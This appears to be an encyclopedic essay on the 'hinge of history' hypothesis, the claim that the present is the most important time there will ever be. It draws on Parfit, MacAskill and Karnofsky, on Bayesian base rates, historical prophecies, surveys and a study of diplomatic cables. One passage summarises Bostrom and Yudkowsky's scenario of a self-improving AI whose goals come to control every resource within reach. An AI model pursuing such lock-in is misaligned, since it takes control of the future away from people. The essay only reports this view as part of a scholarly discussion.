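# The belief that one's own era is the turning point of history

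## What does it mean to say that our time is history's turning point?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit claimed that the next few centuries would be "the most important in human history". He returned to the idea in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), writing, "We live during the hinge of history." He wrote that the discoveries of the last two centuries had changed the world faster than ever before, and that people would soon be able to change themselves and their successors. If humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. The hinge of history hypothesis, the claim that we live at the most important time there will ever be, takes its name from this passage.

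The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, pointed out that Parfit asserts the claim in his books without arguing for it. Parfit came closest to an argument in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, where he remarked that a single disaster, such as the impact of a very large asteroid, can end human history while everybody lives on one planet, but probably cannot once people have spread out. He also went further in the talk than in either book, saying that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe.

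The idea has since been taken up in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The EA Forum's *Hinge of history*, a reference entry on the movement's discussion site, names Parfit, the philosopher Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as open supporters. MacAskill, who helped to found the movement, thinks the claim very unlikely, mainly because any one period has such a small chance of being the turning point before any evidence is considered.

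### Four claims that sound alike

Somebody who calls the present a turning point may mean any of at least four things. In rising order of strength:

1. Change is unusually fast now.
2. This is the most important period so far.
3. This is the most important period there will ever be.
4. People alive now are among the most influential who will ever live.

Growth rates could largely settle the claim about speed. The claim about the past requires a judgement of history, which is harder, but the evidence exists. Defending any claim that includes "ever" requires comparing the present with the entire future.

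An educated Londoner in 1690 might have thought that his age mattered more than any earlier one, because people had at last found a reliable way of learning how nature works. He would have had a good case. If he had added that no later age would matter more, he would probably have been wrong, because the twentieth century brought weapons that might kill everyone, which he could not have foreseen. His evidence about the Scientific Revolution supported only the comparison with earlier ages.

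The length of the period matters too. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines the first bacteria claiming to live in the most important five-billion-year period, the one in which complex animals would evolve. The first complex animals claim the most important eon, and someone in the Scientific Revolution claims the most important millennium. In 2080 a "digital person", a mind running on a computer, claims the most important decade. Karnofsky remarks that all of them could be right. Their claims are compatible because a claim about a millennium, for example, leaves open which of its centuries mattered most.

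Parfit's claim was about the next few centuries. If the decisive events fall in the 2250s, he would be right, but nobody alive today would be among the most influential people in history. MacAskill deliberately chose a bolder version, on which people living now are among the very most influential (the top million, say) of the astronomical number who will ever live. Population size can also make a period's importance differ from the influence of an individual living in it. In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill observed that the twentieth century could have been more important than the seventeenth even if a single well-meaning person could have done more in the seventeenth, when about a fifth as many people were alive.

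The claim also depends on whom the century is most important for. Karnofsky notes that some past century may have been the most important one for chimpanzees. He distinguishes the claim that this century is the best chance humans will ever have to shape what comes after them from the claim that it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. If AI that can automate scientific and technological research arrives this century, he gives the first claim at least a 50% chance of being true and the second at least 25%. He calls these figures rough, but he is right to give the bolder claim the lower one.

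Karnofsky says he chose the phrase "most important century" mostly as a wake-up call, and that his general idea will have been right even if something more remarkable happens five billion years from now. For a wake-up call, "enormously important" is enough. MacAskill answers that an altruist with money to give needs the comparison, because if some later time offers better opportunities, the obvious plan is to save the money and pass it on. He concedes that only times the money can reach are relevant. That leaves a claim about the next thousand years or so, which is far less extravagant than a claim about all of time.

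### Pivotal times and influential times

A hunter-gatherer might, by some accident, be able to shape the entire future of the human race and have no way of knowing it. In one sense, no moment could be more important. MacAskill calls such a time pivotal but not influential, because nobody alive then could have known to devote resources to it.

His measure, influentialness, is how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time rather than investing it. Expected good is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The definition comes from the question of whether to spend money now or save it for later. At a real return of 5% a year, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, so a patient altruist has a strong reason to wait unless the present offers something that later centuries will not.

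Under this definition, a person who knew in 1910 what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics but chose not to, oddly counts as highly influential despite having changed nothing, because the definition concerns what a person could do. Knowledge matters as much as opportunity. If you have a 60% chance of spending your money well and your heirs would have an 80% chance, it is better to hand it on, even if doing so loses up to a fifth of what a right decision is worth. The present can therefore fall short either because it holds no unusual opportunities or because people understand too little to use the ones it holds.

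In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen (2022) argues that the concept is less precise than it looks. Expected good depends on whose probabilities are used, and MacAskill stipulates ours. But by our probabilities, people in the past could have done a great deal of expected good, and their ignorance only made them less likely to pick the right act. Mogensen proposes considering what a person would have chosen, given their own beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good, and then using our probabilities to value that choice. This seems to preserve the verdict on the hunter-gatherer.

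The line between spending and investing is harder to draw. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more impartial altruists as investment, yet he allows that someone in 1600 may have had a good direct opportunity to shape lasting values, for instance through religious institutions. Mogensen finds no principle that would classify these two activities differently. The natural principle, that investment is any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, would not work. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter most, would then be investing whenever they acted on their view, so their best opportunities would add nothing to the influentialness of any time.

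Mogensen also objects that MacAskill's version of the claim differs from Parfit's. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that humanity will last long enough to settle the stars, whereas Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. Anyone who knew that MacAskill's version was true would know that extinction was not coming soon, and would have no reason to hurry to prevent it. The objection succeeds as a point about what Parfit meant, though MacAskill says he is not trying to interpret Parfit. MacAskill suggests that Parfit would have accepted that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, people alive now are among the most influential ever. Mogensen would instead require only that the expected number of future people be astronomical, a small change that greatly affects the calculation of how unlikely the claim is.

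### Two routes to the hinge

Most people who accept the claim have one of two ideas in mind. The older is that we live in the time of perils, a period of unusually high extinction risk that ends if humanity survives it. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) imagined the same sequence of events on many planets. Life appears, intelligence evolves, and science gives the inhabitants the means to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits on what they may do and survive, while others perish.

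For high risk to make our time a turning point, the risk must be high now and lower later, and people must be able to influence it in the meantime. If the risk will be even higher in some later century, that century may matter more. If it stays high forever, there is no long future to protect. At a constant risk of 10% a century, a civilisation lasts ten centuries on average. And if nobody can lower the risk, the period is of historical interest but gives nobody a reason to act differently.

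The other picture is value lock-in, an event after which one set of values determines the long-run future. MacAskill associates it above all with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the dangers of AI. In their account, people will build a machine that can improve its own intelligence, each improvement will make the next one easier, and within days or weeks the machine may surpass all of humanity combined. Its goals, or those of whoever controls it, then determine what happens to every resource within reach. In his earlier post, MacAskill credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a more general version, in which the decisive step is any technique for engineering the motives of the next generation, whether through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

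If lock-in is close, nearly everything that matters will be decided within a few decades, which implies the strongest of the four claims. A time of perils might last for centuries and fits Parfit's wording better.

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which is different from both of these pictures. Because the definition compares AI with past events, AI that only just met it would make this one of the most important periods so far, but later periods could be more important. Extending this claim to include the future requires a further premise, such as lock-in, or the premise in Karnofsky's series *The Most Important Century* that this is the last chance to shape how humans cease to be the main force in world events.

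### Chronocentrism

People may also think their own time is decisive without any such picture. In a 1974 article in the journal *Futures*, the sociologist Jib Fowles named this tendency chronocentrism, "the belief that one's own times are paramount, that other periods pale in comparison". The journalist Tom Standage later called it "the egotism that one's own generation is poised on the very cusp of history" in *The Victorian Internet*, his history of the telegraph.

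*Chronocentrism*, a post on the economist Marc Bellemare's blog, also describes chronocentrism as being to time what ethnocentrism is to ethnicity. Bellemare wrote it a few weeks after the world's population reached seven billion, when many commentators were announcing an era of starvation. He worried that people who believe "this time it's different" will accept drastic measures, in this case limits on how many children others may have.

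People who habitually see their own era as history's turning point can still be right, just as a hypochondriac can fall ill. But if people tend to believe this whether or not it is true, their belief gives an outsider little evidence that it is.

### How to weigh evidence for an unlikely claim

We can use Bayes' rule to quantify "rather little". Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has some medical condition. A test detects 90% of those who have it, but also gives a false positive for 5% of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the condition?

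About 1.8% of positive results are correct, though many people guess a high figure. Of 100,000 people, 100 have the condition, and 90 of them test positive. Of the other 99,900, 5% test positive, which is 4,995 people. That makes 5,085 positive results, of which 90 are correct.

The rule is quicker to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior is the probability before the test result, here 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false: 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Multiplying gives odds of 18 to 999, and 18 out of 1,017 is again about 1.8%. That is the posterior, the probability once the evidence is in. (A footnote in MacAskill's 2020 paper defines the Bayes factor as what is really the posterior odds, but his figures follow the standard meaning.)

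The prior in this example is a base rate, the share of comparable cases in which the claim is true. It depends on which cases one counts as comparable, a group called the reference class. Among patients whom a doctor has referred because of their symptoms, perhaps 1 in 20 has the condition, and the same positive result then means a probability of about 49%. There are usually records to help one choose the reference class for a medical test, but for turning points of history that choice is a large part of the dispute.

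MacAskill's 2019 post contains a calculation of this form. Suppose that people at the real hinge of history would certainly see signs of it, and that people at any other time would have a 1% chance of seeing equally convincing signs. The Bayes factor is then 100, which by a common convention counts as decisive evidence, but it raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to a posterior of only about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill based the 1% false-positive rate on the assumption that only one of the last hundred centuries would have looked pivotal to the people living through it. He thought this estimate was conservative, given the rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. If the true rate is higher, the Bayes factor falls in proportion.

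## How often have people believed that their own age was the decisive one?

Examples of this belief appear in almost every period, but nobody knows how common it has been. The examples fit fairly well into four kinds: beliefs that the end was near, that a new age was beginning, that the present was a transition between two ages, or that this was the last chance to act. These beliefs have fared very differently, so it helps to consider them separately.

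### The end is near

Around 50 CE the apostle Paul wrote to the Christians of Thessalonica about what would happen to "we which are alive and remain" when Christ returned. He seems to have expected some of his readers to live to see it. That expectation was wrong about their generation, however later theologians have interpreted the passage.

Christians kept expecting the end of the world after the first deadline passed. *Futures Past*, a collection of essays from the 1960s and 1970s by the German historian Reinhart Koselleck, describes the history of Christianity until well into the sixteenth century as one of constantly expecting the end and constantly postponing it. People interpreted current events as signs that the end was near. Luther saw the Antichrist on the papal throne, Catholics saw him in Luther, and the Turks who besieged Vienna in 1529 seemed to be the people of Gog, who according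 to legend had been locked up in the Caucasus until the last days. Koselleck's short 1975 paper, *The Temporalisation of Concepts*, adds that when a prophecy failed, believers took the failure as grounds for certainty that it would still come true.

William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by the spring of 1844. When that date passed, his followers settled on 22 October. Hiram Edson, one of the followers, later recalled that when Christ did not come that day either, they "wept, and wept, till the day dawn". In 1856, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, a young Xhosa prophet called Nongqawuse announced that the dead would rise and drive out the British if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. Historians estimate that believers killed some 400,000 animals and that about 40,000 people starved. The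 prophecy was wrong, but the Xhosa had good reason to think that their world was in danger, because they were losing their land to the Cape Colony and their herds to lung disease.

This run of failures is weaker evidence against such prophecies than it may seem, because if a prophecy of the literal end of the world had come true, nobody would be here to record it.

### A new age is beginning

In 184 CE the Yellow Turbans, a religious movement of Chinese peasants, rose against the Han dynasty under the slogan that the Blue Heaven was dead and the Yellow Heaven would rise. The government defeated their main armies within the year. But the generals who had raised troops to fight them then fought one another, and the dynasty, which had ruled for most of four centuries, was gone by 220. The rebels were right that an age was ending, though they did not rule the one that followed.

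Thomas Paine told American colonists in *Common Sense* (1776), "We have it in our power to begin the world over again." Allowing for the rhetoric, he was right, since the republic the colonists founded became a model for constitutions on several continents.

In the summer of 1989, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested in his essay *The End of History?* that the world might have reached "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with liberal democracy as the last form of government. The Berlin Wall fell a few months later, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Fukuyama was partly right, in that no rival doctrine has since won communism's international following, but China has grown rich under one-party rule and the spread of democracy has stalled. He is an odd case because he thought the ideological contest was over and expected boredom to follow.

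### We live in a transition

Thomas Carlyle, in *Signs of the Times* (1829), called his period "the Mechanical Age". John Stuart Mill, in his 1831 newspaper series *The Spirit of the Age*, called it "an age of transition", in which people had outgrown their old institutions and had not yet found new ones. Both were right, since Britain was becoming the first industrial society and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

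Li Hongzhang, one of the most powerful officials in China, told the throne in 1872 that the arrival of the Western powers was the greatest change in more than three thousand years. He said this to argue for building steamships, but he was also right, since the imperial system collapsed forty years later.

*The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum that a committee of American scientists, economists and activists sent to President Johnson in 1964, was partly right. It described revolutions in weapons, in human rights and in "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. "A new era of production has begun," the committee wrote. It expected machines to need less and less human labour, and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. American unemployment was then a little over 5%, and by 1969 it had fallen to 3.5%. The committee was wrong about jobs over any period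 its readers could have planned for, but right about civil rights, on which Congress passed a landmark act within months.

### This is the last chance to act

Some time after 247 BCE, Li Si, an adviser at the court of Qin, urged its young king to conquer the other Chinese states immediately. "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages," he said, and warned that if the king let it pass, the other states would form an alliance that nobody could ever defeat. MacAskill quotes the speech as an example of salience bias. In his view, people see the importance of current events much more easily than that of a past they take for granted or a future they cannot picture.

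This is a strange example because the plan worked. By 221 BCE the king of Qin had conquered the last of his rivals and taken the title of First Emperor. His dynasty lasted only fifteen years, but later dynasties kept his model of one emperor governing through appointed officials, with interruptions, until 1912. "Ten thousand ages" was an exaggeration, but few moments in Chinese history have a better claim to being decisive.

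MacAskill could answer that a biased man is sometimes right by luck, and that Li Si had no way to compare his moment with the ages to come. That is fair, but it shows only that Li Si claimed more than he could know, not that he overrated his own time, so his speech doesn't belong in a list of such errors. The speech is also weak evidence of foresight. The historian Sima Qian wrote it down about 150 years later, when everybody knew who had won. Advisers to the six losing kings may have said much the same thing, and nobody had a reason to preserve their words.

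The same tone returned after the First World War. In *Man and Metals* (1932), a history of mining, T. A. Rickard wrote that the war had brought civilisation "to the very brink of perdition" and asked whether people would mend their ways. He was partly right. The second war killed far more people than the first and brought the bombing of cities that some writers had predicted, but civilisation survived.

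In June 1946, after the invention of the atomic bomb, the American financier Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that its delegates had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. Although the world rejected what Baruch had described as its alternative to death, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty years since. He was right that the danger was new and would last, but so far he has been wrong that there were only two possible outcomes. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow went further and wrongly declared it certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years.

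In this small collection, claims that an age is one of transition have held up best, and claims that the world is about to end have held up worst. This is roughly what one would expect, since claims of transition assert less. Mill only had to compare his own time with the past, while Miller's claim depended on the world ending.

### What surveys have counted

Anecdotes show only that some people have believed their own age was the decisive one. Estimating what share of people believed it requires surveys, which cover only recent decades and mostly the United States.

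In April 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults whether "we are living in the end times", and 39% thought so while 58% did not. The share was 76% among members of historically Black Protestant churches, 63% among evangelicals, 27% among Catholics and 23% among people with no religion. Pew drew its panel by random sampling of home addresses, so the figures should be close to the true national shares at that time, two years into a pandemic. It is less clear what people meant by "end times". Only 10% of the same respondents thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime, so many people apparently believe in end times that may continue after their own deaths.

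Nearly a third of the 1,409 Americans surveyed for *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) expected the world to end within their lifetime. The psychologists had first run six pilot studies with 2,079 people, and they pre-registered the survey, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The survey also measured whether people thought that humans would cause the end, whether God or another supernatural force would, how much control they felt they had, and whether the end would be good or bad.

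People who thought that the end was close, or that humans would cause it, rated global risks such as pandemics and nuclear war as more severe. Those who expected the end soon were also more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget on the problem, while those who believed that God controls the end were less willing. People in both groups might tell a pollster that the last days are here, but only those who think human action can change the outcome believe that people alive now have unusual influence.

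The one-third figure comes from a sample that may not represent Americans as a whole. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the team sought out Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. The sample included no followers of religions with a cyclical view of time. People also mean different things by "end of the world". Billet told the German broadcaster DW in *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean human extinction, some the destruction of the planet, and others a collapse or transformation of civilisation that may even lead to a utopia.

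People may also say such things without fully believing them. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an international Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven said they thought the end was near, and 8% named December of that year, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few of these people seem to have acted on the belief by taking out large loans they did not expect to repay.

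If about a third of people in an ordinary decade thought that the end was close, the fact that someone believed it could at most triple the odds that it was true. Even if everyone would believe it when it was true, the Bayes factor would be only three. Any reasons the person gives have to be weighed separately.

### The most important election of our lifetime

There is much better data on a smaller claim, that the coming election matters more than earlier ones, because American pollsters have repeatedly asked voters about it. Before each of seven presidential elections, Gallup asked registered voters whether the outcome mattered more to them than in previous years (Gallup, 2020).

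| Election | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | President's party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 41% | 45% | 47% | Democratic |
| 2000 | 47% | 45% | 52% | Democratic |
| 2004 | 72% | 77% | 69% | Republican |
| 2008 | 74% | 80% | 74% | Republican |
| 2012 | 70% | 66% | 85% | Democratic |
| 2016 | 71% | 69% | 80% | Democratic |
| 2020 | 77% | 85% | 79% | Republican |

In all seven years, supporters of the party out of the White House were more likely to think that the election mattered more. Republicans and Democrats were judging the same contest, so at least some of the difference comes from whether their party held the White House. The jump after 2000 counts against the idea that voters always think this way. Gallup (2016) suggests several possible causes, including the Florida recount, terrorism, the Iraq War and social media.

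Survey results vary considerably with the wording of the question. In 2008, 74% said that the election mattered more to them, but Gallup (2008) found that 92% agreed that "the stakes in this presidential election are higher than in previous years". Other pollsters have asked for a stronger judgement. YouGov (2020) found that 69% of 6,547 adults considered that year's election the most important of their lifetime, and Rasmussen Reports' *The Most Important Election in Your Lifetime?* (2024) found that 73% of 2,008 likely voters said the same of the 2024 election. Both majorities could be right if 2024 mattered more than 2020, but anyone who makes this claim at every election is committed to the view that elections grow more important every four years.

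Politicians have long described upcoming elections as decisive. History News Network's *Is This the Most Important Election in History?* reprints some of the quotations that the *New York Times* gathered in 2004. The earliest is from 1864, when a supporter of Lincoln said that there had never been an election as important as the one approaching. His claim was plausible, since the Civil War was still undecided. It is harder to defend the claim of a Republican leader in New York who, in 1924, called the contest between Calvin Coolidge and John W. Davis the most important since that war.

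In *The Most Important Election in History*, published in The American Scholar, Christopher Clausen wonders whether any election has passed without someone making that claim, and supposes that such cases are "so rare that they never get recorded". The *Times* selection does not support this. It covers 11 of the 36 presidential elections from 1864 to 2004, including all eight from 1976 onwards but only three of the 28 before that. Perhaps the claim became more common, or perhaps recent newspapers were easier to search.

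Word counts look more objective. According to *The Unfolding of a New Era* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2026), the frequency of the phrases "age of AI" and "era of AI" is almost flat across two hundred years of books scanned by Google, then rises sharply. That pattern was almost inevitable, since nobody used the term "artificial intelligence" before the 1950s. A useful count would add up all phrases of this type, from "the age of steam" to "the space age", and check whether the total has risen. Even that would measure how authors talk and sell books, which is quite different from what people believe.

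### Ages that did not think themselves special

There is also plenty of evidence of people who did not see their own age as decisive. The Greek poet Hesiod, around 700 BCE, placed himself in an age of iron, the worst of five, and wished that he had either died earlier or been born later. Marcus Aurelius, who ruled Rome during a plague and a long frontier war, thought that any sensible man of forty had already seen everything that had been and everything that would be. Many Japanese Buddhists believed that the last and most degenerate age of the Buddha's teaching had begun in 1052, but they expected it to last ten thousand years. In 1377 the North African historian Ibn Khaldun, who had lost both parents to the Black Death, wrote that the world seemed to have been created anew, but he also held that dynasties rise and fall in a cycle of about three generations.

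Koselleck's general account of this belief starts with a picture that Albrecht Altdorfer painted in 1529 of Alexander the Great's victory over the Persians in 333 BCE. Altdorfer wrote the numbers of fighters and dead on the armies' banners but left out the year, and he made most of the Persians look like the Turks who were then outside Vienna. Koselleck reads the painting as showing no historical distance between past and present. When the critic Friedrich Schlegel saw it almost three hundred years later, he immediately recognised it as a work from an age of chivalry, different from both Alexander's time and his own.

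In between, Koselleck argues, people had stopped basing their expectations of the future on past experience. Aristotle had treated democracy as one of a fixed set of constitutions, so a Greek could forecast a city's future from what had happened to other cities. By the 1790s German admirers of the French Revolution regarded democracy as a goal that people had a duty to approach even if they never reached it, and nothing in the past showed what it would be like. The vocabulary changed too, as Germans began only around the 1780s to speak of "progress" in the singular, and of "history itself" instead of the history of France or of Charlemagne. Christians had also expected a future unlike the present, but they believed that God had fixed its outline and that no human plan could alter it.

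Mill, writing at the time, doubted that the phrase "the spirit of the age" was more than fifty years old, which would date it to the same decade at the earliest. He also wrote that comparing one's own age with others had never before been the dominant idea of any age.

If Koselleck is right, for most of history few people thought that their own time would decide an open future, because few imagined the future as open. That would affect arguments that cover a hundred centuries, such as MacAskill's estimate of false alarms, because the full belief could have been common in only two or three of them. But Koselleck's evidence is mostly the vocabulary of educated Europeans. Li Si had no word for progress, yet he told his king that a decision made then would create an order that had never existed. It seems more likely that such beliefs are very old, and that people began to talk this way routinely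 only in the late eighteenth century.

The fear that technology is about to destroy civilisation may be younger still. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), the essayist Ben Landau-Taylor found no sign of it in the Industrial Revolution of the 1770s and almost none in the 1860s, when trains and mass production were changing daily life in the cities. Intellectuals worried that Britain's coal would run out, but the public took no notice. He argues that popular fear began just after the First World War, when nearly every commentator in the West suddenly expected ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. That fear helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. Since then the feared cause has changed from nuclear war to pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI.

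Landau-Taylor comments that the demand for such apocalypses far exceeds the supply. His dates could also mean that people were responding to real events. Fear of technological destruction spread after a war in which technology had killed millions of people, and it grew when scientists built a weapon that could destroy a city. He notes, however, that the First World War killed about the same share of people as the Napoleonic Wars, which had no such effect. He thinks the shock was greater because many people had believed that humanity was leaving war behind.

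Landau-Taylor's negative claim is the weaker part of his argument. Nobody polled the public in the 1860s, so he relies on his reading of what people wrote. There are a few exceptions, such as Samuel Butler's 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, which called for war to the death against machines before they became our masters. A few pieces like that do not amount to a popular movement, so Landau-Taylor may well be right, but only a systematic search of newspapers and sermons could confirm it.

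### Why there is no census

Nobody can measure how common this belief was in every century, because polling began in earnest only in the 1930s. Earlier evidence comes from people who could write and whose words someone chose to keep. People who thought the world was about to change had more reason to write about it than people who expected next year to be like this one, so the surviving record probably overstates how common the belief was.

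Lists of failed prophecies add a further bias, because their compilers choose the entries by how they turned out. Suppose that over the centuries a thousand people announced a turning point and a hundred of them were right. A book that collects two hundred of the failures will show a success rate of zero, even if every entry is accurate. Such books all include Miller but leave out Paine, because once a claim like his comes true, people treat it as history rather than prophecy. The *Times* selection of election quotations likewise contains nothing from 1860 or 1932, two of the elections that Clausen himself considers among the most important.

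Lists of these claims also pick up errors as people copy them. Clausen quotes a *New York Times* editorial of July 1864 as calling the coming election the most important yet. According to the newspaper's own selection, the first half of that quotation comes from a general who was campaigning for Lincoln in March 1864 and the second half from an editorial of 1888, so the quotation combines claims about two different elections.

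Lists of people who thought their own age was decisive cannot show how often people saw nothing special about their own period, and without that number nobody can work out a rate of false alarms. A researcher could get closer by choosing a source before knowing what it contains, such as every New Year editorial in one newspaper over two centuries, and recording the quiet years along with the dramatic ones. Gallup's question about whether an election matters more than usual comes closest to this design, because the pollsters asked it before each result was known and published whatever voters answered. The first two times they asked, most voters did not think the election mattered more than usual.

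## Did people notice real turning points while living through them?

People can also live through a decisive moment without noticing it. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that this is partly unavoidable, because an event's importance depends on what happens afterwards.

### Danto's ideal chronicler

Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and instantly writes it all down. In May 1618 a group of Protestant nobles threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a window of Prague Castle. The chronicler could have recorded everything that was said and done, but could not have written that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could know that the war would last thirty years. Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes one event by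 referring to a later one. Histories contain many such sentences, which cannot appear in any record made at the time.

*What did Danto show?*, a philosophy paper, accepts this argument but doubts its importance. It distinguishes two reasons why a perfect observer might miss the significance of an event. The outcome may still be open, as when an animal population splits in two and biologists can't tell until many generations later whether a new species began that day. Or the observer may lack a concept needed to recognize the event's significance. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and saw no trace of the glaciers that had carved it, although scored rocks and moraines lay all around them. Darwin later wrote that the valley's history was as plain to see as that of a burnt-down house.

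The paper concludes that none of this matters much in practice, because everybody already knows that an explanation has to wait until the outcome is settled. That conclusion is too hasty when people are deciding whether to act now. Danto's argument is also limited, because it rules out knowing the result in advance, but people can often judge the stakes without knowing the result. Anyone who watches a man bet his house on one spin of a roulette wheel knows that the spin matters before the ball lands. MacAskill's influentialness is a measure of this kind, since it depends on the possible outcomes and their probabilities. So a person could in principle recognise an influential time while living in it, but only evidence can show how often people do.

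### Two million diplomatic cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) provides the best quantitative evidence. It analyzed 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its diplomats exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Most dealt with routine matters such as travel schedules and embassy receptions. Decades later, the historians who compile *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's official record, chose 1,723 of the cables (0.09%) for publication.

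The diplomats had never rated their cables for historical importance, so the team had to infer what they thought. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables, picked out 22 details about how cables were handled, and gave each detail a positive or negative weight. A high secrecy classification or a code word that sent a cable to the president or secretary of state raised its score, and an administrative label lowered it. The team admits this is an imperfect stand-in for the diplomats' opinions. For example, a report of a confidential meeting can be very sensitive but unimportant ten years later.

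The scores did contain information, since eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution, the second treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia.

To measure accuracy, the team used the F1 score, which combines two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged cables that historians later chose. Recall is the share of the chosen cables that the method had flagged. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

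F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Flagging every cable would give perfect recall, but precision on the full set would be 0.09% and the F1 score about 0.002.

When the team mixed the chosen cables with an equal number of others, the diplomats' labels scored 0.86. The score fell to 0.33 with 50 ordinary cables for every chosen one, to 0.24 with 100, and to 0.05 on the full set, where the ratio was 1,132 to 1. The labels stayed the same, but when nearly every cable is unimportant, false alarms far outnumber correct results, as they do in a test for a rare medical condition.

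The team then tried to approximate Danto's chronicler with a machine-learning model, which combined a large number of simple decision rules. It could use all the handling information and also the text of each cable, summarised as a mixture of 500 topics. The model learned from the cables of 1973 to 1978 which kinds historians had chosen, and the team tested it on those of 1979. These were the results for the 321,654 cables of that year:

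| | Diplomats' labels | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and historians chose them | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but historians did not choose them | 753 | 173 |
| Not flagged, but historians chose them | 151 | 141 |
| Not flagged, and historians did not choose them | 320,733 | 321,313 |
| Share of flagged cables that historians chose | 2.2% | 13.5% |

The model's F1 score was 0.14, about four times the labels' score on the same cables. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) compared 0.14 with 0.05, the labels' score for all seven years, which makes the improvement look smaller. The team used the cut-off that gave each method its best score, so the figures overstate how well both methods perform.

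The two methods also succeeded with mostly different cables. Only 3 of the 17 that the labels correctly picked out were among the model's 27. The model ranked very high a report that Saddam Hussein was firmly in charge of Iraq, although its sender had not marked it as urgent. But it gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified administrative cable about the State Department's policy of not hiring gay people, which historians included because it now looks like part of the history of gay rights.

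Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was substantially right. Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present". But the same figures also support a kinder reading. For 1979, historians chose 168 of 321,654 cables, a base rate of 0.05%. They chose 2.2% of the cables that the labels flagged, which is 42 times the base rate. The labels flagged 10.1% of the cables that historians chose and 0.23% of the rest, so a flag had a Bayes factor of about 43, which is strong evidence by most standards. A flagged cable still had only a 2.2% chance of being chosen because historians chose so few cables overall.

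The absence of a diplomat's flag gave almost no reason to think a cable was unimportant. Historians chose 0.047% of the unflagged cables, barely less than the 0.052% they chose overall.

### From cables to centuries

This result may not hold for whole eras. A diplomat could know that the Iranian Revolution was historic without being able to guess which of the many cables about it a historian would print. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had identified correctly, and the team estimates that counting these as correct would raise the model's score to 0.24. Eight correct subjects out of ten may therefore be a fairer measure of the diplomats' judgement of events than the 2.2%. However, ten cables are a tiny sample, and the team decided afterwards which events counted as major.

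The base rates also differ. One cable in 1,133 made it into the official record, but civilisation has lasted far fewer than a thousand centuries. If one century in a hundred were decisive, and a contemporary's opinion were as informative as a diplomat's flag on a cable, that opinion would raise the probability from 1% to about 30%. But the flag was that informative only because diplomats used it sparingly. People have announced turning points far more freely, so their opinions would raise the probability much less.

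The study also assumes that the historians chose correctly, and just a few historians made the choice, as the Yale sociologist Emily Erikson pointed out to Scientific American. Others might have chosen differently. Risi and colleagues ask how much scholars would agree about which records matter, but they have no data on it.

In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose testing historians' judgement with a "retrodiction tournament". Organisers would collect newly released documents, describe the background to historians who had not seen them, and ask each historian what the documents contain and how confident they are. They have not yet reported any results, and the tournament would test how well historians fill gaps in the record, not how well they judge the importance of events. To test that, historians in a similar contest could read newspapers from an unfamiliar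 country and pick out the events that mattered fifty years later.

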